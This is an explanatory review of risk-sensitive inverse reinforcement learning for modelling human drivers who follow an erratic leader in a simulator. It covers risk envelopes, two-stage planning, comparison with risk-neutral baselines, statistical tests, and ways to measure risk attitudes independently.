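As in 2017, the cost at each moment is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The six features penalise

- being less than 2.5 metres behind the leader, which is roughly where the cars collide;
- being more than 2.5 metres behind the leader;
- driving faster or slower than the leader;
- abrupt changes in acceleration;
- being out of line with the leader sideways;
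- crossing the edges of the road.

The penalty for abrupt changes is a sum of squares, while the other five penalties become almost linear as the deviation grows. The researchers set the steepness of each feature by hand and fitted the weights. If the first two features had equal weights, the penalty at the 2.5-metre mark would rise 20 times as fast towards the leader as away from it. The model has no separate penalty for a collision, so a crash and a near miss differ only in the size of the penalty.

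The leader's worst manoeuvre for the driver depends on the gap between the cars. If the driver is close behind, the leader's deceleration risks a collision. Acceleration may be worse when the driver is far behind, because it lengthens the gap, whereas deceleration lets the driver catch up. A cautious driver in this model may therefore sometimes prepare for the leader to accelerate rather than brake.

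### Planning over two draws

The modelled driver plans in stages of 1.5 seconds, each beginning 0.7 seconds before a draw and ending 0.8 seconds after it. The researchers chose this timing because it roughly matched how participants drove in the training phase. Each plan covers two stages, or three seconds, and includes two draws. The driver carries out the first stage and then makes a new two-stage plan.

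Looking further ahead makes sense when driving because a car has momentum, so its speed at the end of one stage limits what the driver can do in the next. Singh and colleagues found that the risk-neutral model also predicted better with two stages than with one, so they report the comparison only for two stages.

#### Why the linear program fails

In 2017, Majumdar and colleagues could compute the responses to manoeuvres that had not been drawn, because the driver in their model faced no further uncertainty after the draw.

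This no longer works when the driver anticipates a second draw. Suppose the leader changes lanes and the analyst wants to know what the driver would have done if the leader had braked instead. The driver would have responded to the braking while preparing for the next draw, so the answer depends on the driver's risk envelope, which the analyst is trying to find.

If the analyst leaves the missing responses as unknowns in the optimality conditions, the problem is no longer a linear program, because the conditions are non-linear in these unknowns. Singh and colleagues describe this problem as non-convex and intractable.

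The second draw also means that the costs can't be estimated from the react phases alone, as they were in 2017. Attitude to risk now affects every phase, because the driver is already preparing for the next draw while reacting to the last one. Singh and colleagues therefore had to estimate the weights and the envelope together.

#### Nested risk measures

The model also needs a rule for assessing two draws in a row. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the costs of the two stages. Singh and colleagues assume that the driver minimises

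$$\rho_0\big(C_1 + \rho_1(C_2)\big).$$

The inner measure $\rho_1$ gives the risk of the second stage separately for each manoeuvre that the first draw might produce. The outer measure $\rho_0$ gives the risk of the first-stage cost plus this second-stage risk. Both use the same envelope. Singh and colleagues cite Ruszczyński (2010) for the claim that a risk measure must have this nested form for its assessments to stay rational over time. Without it, a driver might plan one response to braking and then prefer another as soon as the leader brakes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

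Nesting the risk measure can make the driver more cautious than applying it once to the total cost. Suppose each slow-down has a cost of 1 and a probability of 0.3, and the driver uses conditional value-at-risk with $\alpha = 0.3$. The driver then treats a slow-down as certain at each draw, so the nested risk over two draws is 2. The mean cost in the worst 30 per cent of two-draw sequences is 1.3, because the leader slows down twice in only 9 per cent of all sequences.

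### A menu of control sequences

Singh and colleagues wanted a model that tolerates imperfect driving, so they adopted the Boltzmann rule. They first considered applying it to every possible plan, with a separate reaction to each manoeuvre, but the rule requires a sum over all the plans, and there are far too many. They judged one common approximation intractable and another too imprecise.

Singh and colleagues therefore restricted the driver to a small set of control sequences, each of which fixes the acceleration and steering for a whole stage. They derived each participant's set from that person's own driving in the training phase, using K-means clustering, which groups similar sequences and represents each group by its average. Each set had 15 sequences for the first stage and 5 for the second. Using fewer sequences in the second stage reduces computation, and the researchers also cite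 evidence from human walking that people plan later movements in less detail.

Even with these menus, one decision involves 15 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 combinations of the driver's sequences and the leader's manoeuvres. A third stage with five more sequences would multiply that number by 20. To fit the model, the researchers replaced each recorded segment with the most similar sequence on the first-stage menu. If the training minute contained 40 segments, each of the 15 sequences represented fewer than three of them on average.

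Each sequence in the menu continues through the draw regardless of what the leader does, so the modelled driver cannot react until the next stage begins 0.8 seconds later. The driver in the 2017 model could react after a tenth of a second, which is faster than any person. The new delay is probably more realistic, but actual participants did not have to wait for a stage to end. If they braked half a second after a draw, the model counts the braking as part of a plan made before the draw. This affects the risk-neutral model in the same way, so it does not obviously favour either model.

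### The envelope as a box

The 2017 method let the driving itself determine the directions in which it cut the simplex. Singh and colleagues instead fixed the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and fitted only their positions. They call this approach semi-parametric. The envelope is

$$\mathcal{P}_r = \{v \in \Delta : a_j^{\top} v \le b_j - r_j,\; j = 1, \dots, M\}, \qquad b_j = \max_{v \in \Delta} a_j^{\top} v.$$

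Here $v$ is a probability distribution over the leader's manoeuvres and $\Delta$ is the probability simplex. The vector $a_j$ is perpendicular to face $j$. The number $b_j$ places the face at the edge of the simplex, and the offset $r_j$ moves it inwards. If all the offsets are zero, the envelope is the whole simplex.

The experiment used eight normals, two for each manoeuvre. One is $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the other is $-e_i$. Since $e_i^{\top} v$ is just $v_i$, the probability of manoeuvre $i$, its maximum over the simplex is 1 and the constraint becomes $v_i \le 1 - r_i^{+}$. The maximum of $-v_i$ is 0, so the other constraint is $-v_i \le -r_i^{-}$. Together they give

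$$r_i^{-} \le v_i \le 1 - r_i^{+} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 4.$$

The envelope is therefore the set of probability distributions in which each manoeuvre's probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. It contains at least one distribution as long as no lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the lower bounds sum to at most one and the upper bounds sum to at least one.

Such a box can represent several familiar attitudes. If both bounds equal the true probability $p(i)$ of each manoeuvre $i$, the driver is risk-neutral. Lower bounds of zero and upper bounds of $p(i)/\alpha$ give conditional value-at-risk. If the bounds equal each other but differ from the true probabilities, the driver has definite but mistaken beliefs about what the leader will do.

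A box cannot represent every relation between the manoeuvres. For example, a driver might be unsure how often the leader changes speed but believe that it brakes twice as often as it accelerates. The smallest box around those beliefs also contains distributions in which accelerating is more common than braking. Singh and colleagues say that their approach can recover any envelope with flat faces if it uses enough normals, but the eight they used are too few to do this. They suggest taking the normals from the 2017 method. Their fitted envelopes are easy to read, but the shape depends partly on the researchers' choice of normals.

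### A two-stage decision

The model evaluates a plan by working backwards from the second stage. Let $u$ be a control sequence for the first stage and $u'$ one for the second. The calculation is

$$\tau_2(u') = \rho\big(C_2(u')\big), \qquad \tau_1(u) = \rho\Big(C_1(u) + \operatorname{softmin}_{u'} \tau_2(u')\Big), \qquad P(u) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, \tau_1(u)\big).$$

This is a soft Bellman recursion, which allows for noise in the driver's choice at the later stage as well. An ordinary Bellman recursion assumes that the driver will choose the best option at that stage.

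Suppose for simplicity that the driver has only two options in each stage. In the first stage, the driver can hold speed or ease off. If the driver holds speed and the leader decelerates, the gap becomes short, and in the second stage the driver must brake or hold speed again. The second-stage costs depend on the leader's next manoeuvre.

| Leader's next manoeuvre | Probability bounds in the driver's envelope | Cost if the driver brakes | Cost if the driver holds speed |
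|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 0.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 to 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Decelerate | 0.2 to 0.6 | 6 | 12 |
| Change lane | 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 2 |

To find the worst distribution in a box, we first give each manoeuvre its lower bound. The remaining probability goes to the manoeuvre with the highest cost until it reaches its upper bound, then to the one with the next highest cost, and so on. The lower bounds in the table sum to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to assign.

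If the driver brakes, another deceleration has the highest cost. Its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 goes to acceleration, raising its probability to 0.3. The risk of braking is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.5. If the driver holds speed, deceleration again has a probability of 0.6, and the risk is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.

With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann rule gives braking a probability of about 92 per cent. The soft minimum is the average of 5.5 and 8 weighted by the probabilities of the two actions, or about 5.7. The model uses this number in the first stage as the cost of having a short gap behind a slowing leader.

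Suppose holding speed has a first-stage cost of 3 whatever the leader does. If the leader decelerates, the second stage adds 5.7, for a total of 8.7. After any other manoeuvre the gap is safe, so the second stage adds nothing. Suppose also that easing off has a total cost of 5 in every case. The worst distribution again gives deceleration a probability of 0.6, so the risk of holding speed is 0.6 × 8.7 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.4. Easing off has a risk of 5, and the model gives a probability of about 80 per cent that the driver will choose it.

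A risk-neutral driver with the same costs would use the true probabilities. At the second stage, the expected cost would be 4.9 for braking and 5.0 for holding speed, so the choice would be nearly even, with a soft minimum of 4.95. At the first stage, holding speed would have an expected cost of 0.3 × 7.95 + 0.7 × 3, or about 4.5, which is lower than the cost of 5 for easing off. The risk-neutral model therefore predicts easing off about 37 per cent of the time. If the participant did ease off, the segment favours the risk-sensitive model.

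(The main text of the paper defines the soft minimum by a different formula, $-\log \sum \exp(-\tau)$, but the researchers used the weighted average because it was numerically more stable. The logarithmic formula gives a bonus for having options. For five options with a cost of 6 each, it gives about 4.4, while the average is 6.)

### Fitting the model

Singh and colleagues looked for the weights and offsets that maximise the average log-probability of the sequences the participant chose in the training segments. RS-IRL has six weights and eight offsets. Because the weights sum to one, it has 13 free parameters to estimate from about a minute of driving, compared with five for the risk-neutral model.

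The computer improves the weights and offsets in small steps, using the slope of the likelihood. The problem is still non-convex, so the search can stop at values that are only locally best. The slope can also be undefined, for instance when several distributions in the envelope tie for the worst, and in such cases the researchers slightly altered the costs. They also tightened any bound that had no effect, in steps of 0.01. For example, an upper bound of 0.6 on one manoeuvre has no effect if the lower bounds on the others leave it a probability of at most 0.5.

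The fit does not optimise the noise parameter $\beta$. Fixing the sum of the weights caused no problem in 2017, but under the Boltzmann rule the scale of the costs matters, because doubling every cost makes choices less random, just as doubling $\beta$ would. With $\beta$ and the sum of the weights both fixed, the fit cannot simply rescale the costs to account for someone who drives unusually consistently or erratically.

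For an optimal driver with known costs, the 2017 method guarantees that its estimate contains the whole true envelope and, under further conditions, that its predictions converge on the driver's actions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the new method loses both guarantees. A box fitted by maximum likelihood can be too small or in the wrong place, and more driving data may not correct it, so the case for the method depends on its results with people.

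In return, the new method copes better with mistakes. Each segment is one term in an average, so bounds that one segment has tightened can move outwards again if the rest of the driving supports it.

### The risk-neutral baseline

RN-IRL uses the same six features, two-stage recursion and Boltzmann choice rule as RS-IRL, except that the recursion replaces each risk measure with the expected cost under the true probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. RN-IRL therefore has no envelope or offsets, and the researchers fitted only its weights.

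In 2018, the risk-neutral baseline, RN-IRL, had its own cost weights, fitted separately from those of RS-IRL. This makes the baseline stronger than in 2017, when the weights came from the react phases and the risk-neutral model could not adjust them. RN-IRL can now account for some cautious driving by raising the penalty for being too close. If it still predicts worse than RS-IRL, the reason cannot be that it had to use costs estimated for another model.

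Singh and colleagues say that RN-IRL coincides with standard maximum-entropy IRL. More exactly, it is close to the action-by-action Boltzmann rule, so it avoids the original maximum-entropy approximation's bias toward risk. But it assumes that drivers act on the true probabilities, even though the researchers never told drivers what those were.

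## Whether better prediction shows aversion to risk

RS-IRL predicted following distance better than RN-IRL for eight of the ten participants in 2017 and for all ten in 2018, when each person's average improvement was between 2.6 and 22 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the risk-sensitive model better predicts what a driver will do in the next few seconds. It is weaker evidence that the drivers were averse to risk, because a driver may keep a long gap for other reasons, and a more flexible model may predict better even if it misrepresents why people drive as they do.

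### Three reasons for the same gap

In the earlier example, a short gap has a cost of 1 if the leader does not brake and 10 if it does. A long gap has a cost of 4 or 5, and the leader brakes with probability 0.3. A risk-neutral driver who knows these numbers keeps the short gap, but at least three other kinds of driver keep the long one.

| Driver | Weight on braking | Cost of a short gap if the leader brakes | Short gap | Long gap |
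|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, but overestimates the probability | 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Risk-neutral, but minds a collision more | 0.3 | 18 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Averse to risk (CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.6 | 10 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

Only the last of these drivers is averse to risk. The first driver would make the same choice with any belief above 0.375, and the second would do so with any cost above 12.

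If the researchers announced the true probability of braking, the first driver would close the gap and the other two would not. No announced probability would separate those two, because both prefer the long gap only when the probability is above 0.1875. An analyst has to measure the cost of a collision in some other way to tell them apart.

Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the general form of this problem in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which compares IRL with the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. They count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten situations and two actions. These unknowns describe the person's rewards, beliefs and patience, but behaviour reveals only ten independent choice probabilities. Economists often fill the gap by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities.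 Rawat and Rust call this a "strong identifying assumption". RN-IRL makes the same assumption about people who were never told the probabilities.

More driving data of the same kind would not solve this. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), even perfect knowledge of a noisy decision-maker's policy does not fully determine the rewards behind it.

Analysts who know the reward can use the method to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and others estimated what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The server either wins or loses, so the reward is 1 or 0. With only two possible results, all players want the highest probability of winning, however cautious they are, which removes most of the difficulty with attitudes to risk. The 2017 driving game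 met these conditions less well, because participants had to guess the size of the penalty for passing the leader as well as the probability of a slow-down.

If a robot only has to predict the next two seconds, it may not matter which explanation is right. It matters more when conditions change. Rawat and Rust show that reward functions that imply the same behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour when the probabilities change. The held-out minute does not test this, because the leader behaved according to the same probabilities as before. In the example, a driver who overestimates the leader's braking will follow more closely after enough experience with the leader, while one who is averse to risk will not.

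### Mistaken probabilities

In the 2017 game, a fairly ordinary mistake could explain why a driver fell back before each draw. A driver who knew only that there were five manoeuvres might have assumed they were equally likely, and so put the probability of a slow-down at 0.2 instead of 0.025. In the simplified calculation for that game, this belief lowers the threshold for backing off from 39 to 0.8/0.2 = 4. A driver who has heard about significant penalties could easily exceed that threshold.

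The same guess does not work for 2018, because with four manoeuvres it gives a deceleration a probability of 0.25, slightly below the true 0.3. However, the fitted envelope of participant 2, who had the largest improvement that year, looks more like a mistaken belief than aversion to risk. Its weight on deceleration runs from about 0.5 to 0.85, which excludes the true probability.

Every CVaR envelope contains the true distribution, because its upper bound on the probability of each outcome, $p(i)/\alpha$, is never below $p(i)$. The same is true of any coherent risk measure that never rates an uncertain cost below its expected value. If the true distribution lay outside the envelope, some cost would have a higher expectation under the true distribution than under any distribution in the envelope, so the measure would rate that cost below its expected value.

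Such a cost exists for participant 2. Suppose a driver incurs a cost of 1 if the leader does not decelerate and 0 if it does. The true expected cost is 0.7. Participant 2's envelope gives "no deceleration" a probability of at most 0.5, so the risk is 0.5. A driver with this envelope would choose the gamble over a certain cost of 0.6, which a person who is risk-averse in the usual sense would never do, because the gamble is worse on average.

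Singh and colleagues describe participant 2 as overweighting the true probability and also being "ambiguous" about it. That seems right, but a participant who was not told the probability may overweight it just by guessing wrong. Participant 5's envelope is distorted in the opposite direction, with a very low weight on deceleration and a wide range for acceleration. Singh and colleagues call this participant ambiguity-averse and report that the participant braked early several times to keep a safe distance. Someone who hardly expects the leader to brake has no obvious reason to keep a safe distance, so this envelope may be compensating for something that the cost features leave out.

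Both papers reply that the setting can count as ambiguous or, because of the training phase, as risky. Neither reading justifies the choice of baseline. If the setting was ambiguous, we have no reason to expect even a risk-neutral driver to use the true probabilities. If participants learned the probabilities from experience, they learned them imperfectly.

### The missing baseline

Neither paper reports the obvious comparison, which is with a risk-neutral driver whose beliefs the analyst estimates from the driving. In the 2018 model, this driver would have one probability for each of the four manoeuvres. Since these sum to one, they would add three free parameters to RN-IRL's five, for a total of eight, compared with 13 for RS-IRL. This model is also a special case of RS-IRL, in which the lower and upper bounds on each manoeuvre's probability are equal, so fitting it should need only small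 changes to the published code.

Any gain by this baseline over RN-IRL would come from replacing the true probabilities with the driver's apparent beliefs. Any further gain by RS-IRL would come from the width of the envelope, which is the part of the model that could represent aversion to risk or ambiguity.

The width affects predictions because the worst distribution depends on the situation. When participant 2 is close to the leader, deceleration is the main danger and the model gives it a weight of up to 0.85. That weight can fall to 0.5 when participant 2 is far behind, because a deceleration then helps close the gap. A single belief would give deceleration the same weight in both situations.

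Some evidence suggests that the width of the envelope did not improve the predictions. For participant 2, RS-IRL did clearly worse than RN-IRL in four of the 51 test segments, all with a gap of five or six car lengths. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors largely to the wide range of probabilities for deceleration. They attribute at least one to "slight overfitting" of the offsets and say that more training data would narrow the range. If a narrower envelope would have predicted better, much of this participant's improvement probably came from expecting more braking, which a fitted belief could reproduce. This is only one participant, though, and the comparison would have to be run for all ten.

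#### Costs that neither model allows

Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting penalties alone cannot reproduce cautious driving. If cautious drivers simply minded collisions more, RN-IRL could have accounted for this in the 2018 study by giving more weight to the penalty for being too close. For participant 2, however, that weight was lower in RN-IRL (0.05) than in RS-IRL (0.09). It was higher in RN-IRL for participant 5 (0.19 compared with 0.07), but RN-IRL still predicted that driver's behaviour less well than RS-IRL did.

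Singh and colleagues' conclusion holds only for the costs that their six features can express. The penalties for being too close and too far away are both zero at 2.5 metres. In both models, the ideal position is therefore almost bumper to bumper, and the main reason to stay further back is what the leader might do next. That position matches the instructions participants were given, but people bring habits from real roads. Even participant 4, whom Singh and colleagues classify as risk-neutral, stayed nearly 13 metres behind.

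RN-IRL cannot represent a driver who is simply comfortable with a 25-metre gap. RS-IRL can approximate this driver by putting a high weight on deceleration, which would look like caution. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, warns that when a model omits something relevant, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints. Here, the risk envelope may instead have absorbed a preference. Adding a cost feature with an adjustable preferred gap would test this.

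Habit is a less plausible explanation for participant 1 in 2017, whose gap opened and closed with the draws.

### Flexibility

RS-IRL contains RN-IRL as a special case, so its best possible fit to the training minute is at least as good as RN-IRL's. But parameters that had only fitted noise would have made its predictions worse on the test minute. Testing on held-out data therefore answers the simplest version of the objection that eight extra offsets can fit anything.

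Better prediction does not show what the offsets captured, because a habit that lasts for two minutes carries over from the training data to the test data just as well as an attitude to risk does. The direction of the errors helps somewhat to distinguish the two. In 2017, RS-IRL had an advantage only in following distance, which suggested that it had captured something about risk.

The 2018 results do not show this pattern. The mean improvement over the ten participants was 10.6 per cent for following distance and 11.0 per cent for sideways position. For velocity, it was 11.4 per cent along the road and 9.8 per cent sideways. Singh and colleagues say that the two models performed comparably in the sideways direction because the main source of risk was the leader's acceleration and deceleration. The sideways errors were small, at 0.19 to 0.42 metres, but they fell by about the same proportion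 as the others. Five of the ten participants had a larger percentage improvement in sideways position than in following distance.

This may be a side effect of the menus. Each option combines a sequence of accelerations with a sequence of steering movements, so a model that picks the right acceleration will often get the right steering too. The leader also changed lanes in about a tenth of draws, so drivers had sideways movement to prepare for. RS-IRL may also have predicted with less noise, which would make its better predictions weaker evidence of aversion to risk.

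#### Sharper choices

In 2018, the reported error for a segment is an average over the 15 sequences on the menu, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them:

$$\text{expected error} = \sum_u P(u)\, e(u),$$

where $e(u)$ is the distance between the recorded trajectory and the one that sequence $u$ would produce. A model can lower this number by ranking the sequences better or by putting more probability on the ones it already ranks highest.

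Suppose the driver has only two possible sequences. The one the driver chose has a cost of 4.0 in the model and an error of zero, and the other has a cost of 4.5 and an error of 2 metres. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann rule gives the chosen sequence a probability of 62 per cent, and the expected error is 0.76 metres. With $\beta = 3$, the probability is 82 per cent and the expected error is 0.36 metres. The expected error falls by about half, although the costs and the preferred sequence are the same.

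The choice of $\beta$ is therefore important, but Singh and colleagues do not give its value. The fit could not adjust $\beta$ or the overall scale of the weights, so RN-IRL could sharpen its predictions only by shifting weight towards features that differed more between sequences. RS-IRL could also increase the differences between sequences by moving the envelope towards manoeuvres for which the costs were further apart.

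Singh and colleagues observe that in one critical segment, RN-IRL's predictions had "high entropy", meaning they were spread over many sequences, while RS-IRL gave the correct braking response a probability of about 0.89. This fits the suspicion that sharper predictions explain part of RS-IRL's improvement. But RN-IRL's most probable trajectory in that segment also wrongly brought the car closer to the leader, so better ranking must account for some of the improvement too.

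A sharper distribution would reduce the expected error in every direction, as happened in the 2018 experiment. In the 2017 experiment, where neither model included noise, sideways predictions did not improve. This is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in many other ways. Fitting $\beta$ separately for each model, or comparing only their most probable predictions, would be an easy way to test this explanation.

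### Ten drivers and one sequence of hazards

Neither paper reports a significance test. A sign test is the simplest one that the published results allow. It counts the participants for whom RS-IRL was more accurate and asks how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. For eight out of ten, the two-sided probability is

$$p = \frac{2\,(45 + 10 + 1)}{2^{10}} \approx 0.11.$$

| Experiment and measure | RS-IRL more accurate | Two-sided $p$ |
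|---|---|---|
| 2017, following distance | 8 of 10 | 0.11 |
| 2017, sideways position | 3 of 7 (3 ties left out) | 1.00 |
| 2018, following distance | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 2018, velocity along the road | 9 of 10 | 0.02 |
| 2018, sideways position | 9 of 10 | 0.02 |
| 2018, sideways velocity | 9 of 10 | 0.02 |

The 2017 result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level under the sign test, which ignores the size of the differences. A signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight, also gives a non-significant result ($p$ is about 0.19), because participant 9's error rose by more than anyone else's fell.

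The 2018 result for following distance is much stronger, because the model did better for all ten drivers. Even so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of drivers it predicts better extends down to about 70 per cent. Neither paper gives the participants' ages or driving experience, so it is hard to know which population they represent.

The sign test also treats the ten results as independent, but in the 2018 experiment all ten drivers faced the same two sequences of manoeuvres, so any peculiarity of those sequences affects every result. In a training minute with 40 draws, the leader decelerates 15 times or more with a probability of about 19 per cent. If that happened, observant drivers would estimate the probability of deceleration at 0.375 or higher, and RN-IRL would be wrong about all of them for the same reason. A $p$ of 0.002 is good evidence that RS-IRL would also do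 better for other drivers who faced these sequences, but it is not evidence about other sequences. To test whether the result generalises that far, researchers would need to give each participant a different sequence.

These tests also cannot distinguish aversion to risk from the other explanations. RS-IRL passes the sign test even for sideways position, where Singh and colleagues do not claim that risk makes much difference.

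### Measuring risk independently

In both experiments, the evidence that a participant was averse to risk came from the same driving the model was meant to explain. Majumdar et al. and Singh et al. compared the envelopes with how cautious the driving looked and found a good match. They did not report a lottery task, a questionnaire or any question about how often participants expected the leader to brake. Each participant came for a single session, so the experiments can't show whether the same person would have a similar envelope a week later.

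Other researchers have collected measures of this kind. Dixit, Harb and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring risk aversion to guide transportation policy*, measured the risk attitudes of students and field participants using lotteries and driving simulators. Yokota, Haga and colleagues, in *Relationship between Risk Perception, Driving Experience, Safety Attitude, and Driving Behavior*, had 30 people use a joystick to rate risk continuously during six video clips, then drive through the same scenes in a simulator and fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes to driving. Researchers could use either design to test whether people with cautious envelopes are also cautious by another measure.

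A separate measure of beliefs would be at least as useful. Chen and Sloan (2014), in *Subjective Beliefs, Deterrence, and the Propensity to Drive While Intoxicated*, studied people's estimates of how likely they were to be stopped by the police or have an accident if they drove drunk. Higher estimates deterred drink-driving, although not in everyone. Beliefs about probabilities thus seem to affect at least some driving decisions, and researchers can ask people about these beliefs.

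Andersen, Fountain and colleagues elicited subjective probabilities in experiments and estimated them under two theories of choice, expected utility and rank-dependent utility. Under rank-dependent utility, people distort probabilities according to how the outcomes rank. The two sets of estimates differed significantly, so an estimate of what people believe depends on what the analyst assumes about their attitude to risk. It helps to measure that attitude separately, in a task where people are told the probabilities. Even then, analysts may have to narrow the possible attitudes in advance. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) uses questions designed to reveal a person's aversion to risk, but it assumes a finite list of candidate attitudes that includes the true one.

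#### Ratings of perceived risk

The most detailed recent example of an independent measure comes from research on automated cars. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people online videos of 105 motorway events, such as a car merging in front and braking hard. They split the videos into short clips, and viewers rated the most dangerous moment of each, producing 141,628 usable ratings.

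A single rating per clip does not show when perceived risk rose or fell, so He and colleagues modelled perceived risk as a sum of curves that rise quickly and decline slowly, each tied to the known time of a manoeuvre. They took the typical shape of these curves from a separate simulator study, in which 25 people rated risk continuously with a handset, and chose the combination that best matched the clip ratings.

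They checked the method on nine simulator events that they had not used to set the shapes. From each continuous rating they kept only the maximum of each six-second segment and the two end points, and reconstructed the rest. The reconstruction had a typical error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a mean rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual ratings. This is a good result, but the maxima came from the same ratings that the method had to reconstruct, so it shows only that the method can fill in a curve from a few points. The check did not test whether online viewers and people in a simulator perceive the same risk.

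The physiological evidence was mixed. Across the nine events, higher peaks in perceived risk went with larger peaks in pupil size, but the correlation of 0.47 was not significant ($p = 0.21$). The correlation for heart rate was negative and also not significant. Pupil size and inferred risk agreed better in timing. Changes in pupil size came a median of 0.4 seconds before changes in inferred risk, and the median correlation was 0.79 after shifting each curve to the best-matching delay. This shifting raises the correlation, however, and alignment was significant in only four of the nine events in a permutation test.

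Such ratings would not measure aversion to risk directly. Someone may rate a moment as dangerous because a collision seems likely or because it would be severe, and the online viewers rated the situation as users of an automated car, with no decisions to make. The ratings would still be useful in the erratic-leader game. If two participants rate the moments before a draw as equally dangerous but one leaves a much longer gap, a difference in perception is unlikely to explain it. If the participant with the longer gap also gives much higher ratings, mistaken probabilities become a more plausible explanation. Asking participants after the practice phase how often the leader had braked would be even easier and would provide direct evidence about the baseline's assumption.

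#### Simulated crashes

Simulator measurements cannot show how people would behave if a crash could hurt them. *Driving risk cognition of passengers in highly automated driving*, a study of passengers' brain activity, acknowledges that a simulator cannot reproduce every factor of real driving. In the two erratic-leader experiments, a collision had no physical consequences, and neither paper mentions performance-based payment. Some participants may have taken more risks than they would on a road, while others may have treated the task as a game and tried hard to avoid losing, so the direction of the error is unclear.

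The leader was also unusual because it manoeuvred at random and on a fixed schedule. On a road, a driver can watch the brake lights of the car ahead and the traffic in front of it, and can often see why it is about to brake. A person's envelope for random manoeuvres may therefore be a poor guide to how they follow an ordinary car, even if it correctly describes their attitude to those manoeuvres.

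## Choosing the hazards so that fewer demonstrations are needed, 2019

A minute of driving seemed too little to locate the risk envelopes of participant 9 in 2017 and participant 2 in 2018, so Majumdar's team and Singh and colleagues both suggested collecting more data. In 2019, Chen and colleagues instead proposed collecting more informative data by letting the algorithm choose what the leader does next. The method worked on simulated experts. People drove in a second test, but the leader's manoeuvres apparently followed fixed probabilities, so it is unclear whether the method would reduce the amount of driving people need to do.

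### Demonstrations that repeat one another

In the 2017 method, the driver's situation and action determine where each demonstration cuts the simplex. An optimal driver who meets the same situation again takes the same action, so the new cut coincides with the old one. Chen and colleagues call such a demonstration redundant.

Random draws produce many repeats when one manoeuvre is common. In the 2017 game, the leader carried on at normal speed with a probability of 0.65. On average, the 30 draws in the fitting minute would include 19.5 of these, nine sideways drifts in either direction, and 1.5 cases of speeding up or slowing down. Participants therefore spent most of the minute following a leader that was driving normally, probably at much the same distance each time.

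The simulated test of the 2017 method did not have this problem because Majumdar and colleagues drew each situation at random from a ten-dimensional normal distribution, so no two of the 20 or so decisions that the method needed were alike. In the same kind of test, Singh and colleagues found that prediction error had already fallen sharply after ten decisions. On a road, however, the gap at one draw depends on the previous manoeuvre and the driver's own habits, so a driver who always hangs back never shows what they would do at a short gap.

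Repeating a demonstration can still be useful, even with a perfect driver. Singh and colleagues point out that each new linear program can search only the remaining distributions instead of the whole simplex. If other demonstrations have removed some distributions in the meantime, the same behaviour in the same situation can produce a deeper cut than before.

Repeats can also do harm with real drivers, who will not respond identically each time they meet the same situation. Each response is another chance for a lapse to cause a permanent wrong cut. The maximum-likelihood method of 2018, however, benefits from repeats, because they help to separate a person's usual behaviour from their lapses. The case against repeats is therefore strongest if demonstrators never make mistakes, since a scheme without repeats relies more heavily on each response.

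### Choosing the next manoeuvre

The leader's manoeuvre affects the driver's next situation, which affects the next cut. Before each draw, the scheme predicts the direction of the next cut for every manoeuvre the leader could make. It compares these directions with the cuts already made and gives a higher probability to manoeuvres likely to produce a new direction. The computer then draws the leader's manoeuvre using these probabilities.

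The comparison uses cosine similarity. For two directions $a$ and $b$, this is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In the 2017 method, the costs of the driver's action under each of the leader's manoeuvres determine the direction of a cut. Suppose the leader can carry on, slow down or drift, and the driver's last action had costs of 1, 10 and 1 in these cases. The cut then limits the weight the driver can put on slowing down. The table gives invented predictions for the next cut.

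| Leader's manoeuvre now | Cost next time if the leader carries on | Cost if it slows down | Cost if it drifts | Cosine with the existing cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Slow down | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Drift | 2 | 3 | 7 | −0.33 |

The scheme would favour a drift over the leader carrying on. If the leader carries on, the next demonstration will again be mostly about slowing down. After a drift, the main danger is another drift, so the driver's response gives information about a different part of the envelope.

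(The cosines in the table use the costs after subtracting their average. Adding a constant to every cost changes neither the driver's choice nor the cut, but it does change the raw cosine. With 100 added to every cost, the raw cosine for the drift would rise from 0.49 to 0.999, and the scheme would see almost no difference between the two directions.)

In a worked step with three disturbances, Chen and colleagues calculate probabilities of 0.5144, 0.3127 and 0.1729. The scheme is about three times as likely to choose the most promising disturbance as the least promising one, but it still passes over the most promising one almost half the time. This caution seems sensible, because the algorithm has to predict what the driver will do in order to predict a cut, and early in a session it knows too little about the driver's envelope to do this reliably.

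How informative a cut is depends on its position as well as its direction. Suppose the existing cut limits the weight on slowing down to 0.6 and another demonstration would lower the limit to 0.4. The two cuts have a cosine of 1, so the second is scored as redundant, although it would remove a large part of the remaining set. Conversely, a cut in a new direction may remove nothing from the remaining set. Estimating how much of the simplex each cut would remove would be more direct, but it would take more computation and depend even more on the predicted action.

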